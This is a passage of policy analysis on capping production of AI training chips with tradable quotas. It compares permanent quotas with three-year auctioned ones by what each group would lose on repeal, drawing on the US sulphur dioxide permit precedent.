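Congress tried to rule out compensation when it capped sulphur dioxide emissions from power stations in 1990. The law says that an emission permit is not property and that the United States may limit or end it. When the EPA tried to make each permit cover fewer emissions, some power companies still sued, and in 2008 a federal appeals court ruled that the agency lacked the authority. The permits lost their value anyway as other rules made them unnecessary. Their price fell from more than $1,000 in late 2005 to less than a dollar at the government's 2012 auction, and the holders received no compensation. Given the 2008 ruling,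 a chip law that denies compensation should also name the official or agency that can reduce the quotas.

### A permanent quota or a three-year one

Suppose a government limits production to a million training-capable chips a year, which adds $37,900 to the price of each. It could give manufacturers free, permanent quotas that they can sell. Or it could auction three-year quotas, selling a third of the total each year and collecting payment in advance. The table shows what each group would lose, in present value at a 10% discount rate, if the government announced repeal just after an auction. Chip owners would lose the same amount under either system.

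| Notice before the cap ends | Holders of permanent quotas | Holders of three-year quotas | Treasury, under three-year quotas | Chip owners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $379 billion | $65 billion | $314 billion | $121 billion |
| Three years | $356 billion | $44 billion | $312 billion | $20 billion |
| Eight years | $233 billion | Nothing | $233 billion | Nothing |

Three-year quotas cut the manufacturers' loss from sudden repeal by more than four-fifths. The treasury would bear that share instead, giving up about $31 billion a year in auction revenue. The treasury might object, but it has other ways to raise money and answers to the government that wants the repeal.

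Three years' notice helps the holders of three-year quotas less than they might expect. Customers who buy chips in the last year of the cap will pay very little extra for them, because the scarcity is about to end, so the premium starts to shrink as soon as the government announces the date. To spare everyone but the treasury a loss, the government would have to give eight years' notice, three to cover the quotas and five to cover the last chips sold at the full premium.

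Refunds would let the government end the cap sooner. If it ended the cap at once and refunded the unused part of each quota, it would pay about $63 billion, or two years of auction revenue, and quota holders would be only about $2 billion short. It could set aside the refund money while the cap was in force. Chip owners would still lose their $121 billion, so some notice would be worthwhile even with refunds.

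The main economic drawback of a three-year quota is that a chip factory lasts much longer than that. A manufacturer that might lose the next auction will invest less, or bid less to cover the risk. Six-year quotas, with a sixth of them auctioned each year, would make planning easier. Sudden repeal would then cost holders about $104 billion, slightly more than a quarter of the loss on permanent quotas.

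Permanent quotas also have a political advantage. Manufacturers with $379 billion at stake would fight attempts to lift the cap, and the public would benefit from their resistance while AI was still dangerous. Auctioned quotas would give manufacturers much less reason to defend the cap, and chip buyers would gain $37.9 billion a year if it ended. Someone who thinks the cap is more likely to end too early than too late might deliberately create the trap by making quotas permanent.

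But manufacturers would defend a cap that had stopped working just as fiercely, and would oppose replacing it with a better safety rule. A law that keeps the cap in force until the legislature votes to end it gives the cap some protection against early repeal without giving anyone a fortune to defend. So three-year auctioned quotas under a cap with no end date are the better choice, if the government can overcome the chipmakers' opposition. If it can't, it could give away most of the quotas for the first three years. Giving away all of them for that period would be worth about $94 billion to the manufacturers, a quarter of the value of permanent quotas, and they would probably ask for an extension, as Chile's shipowners did.
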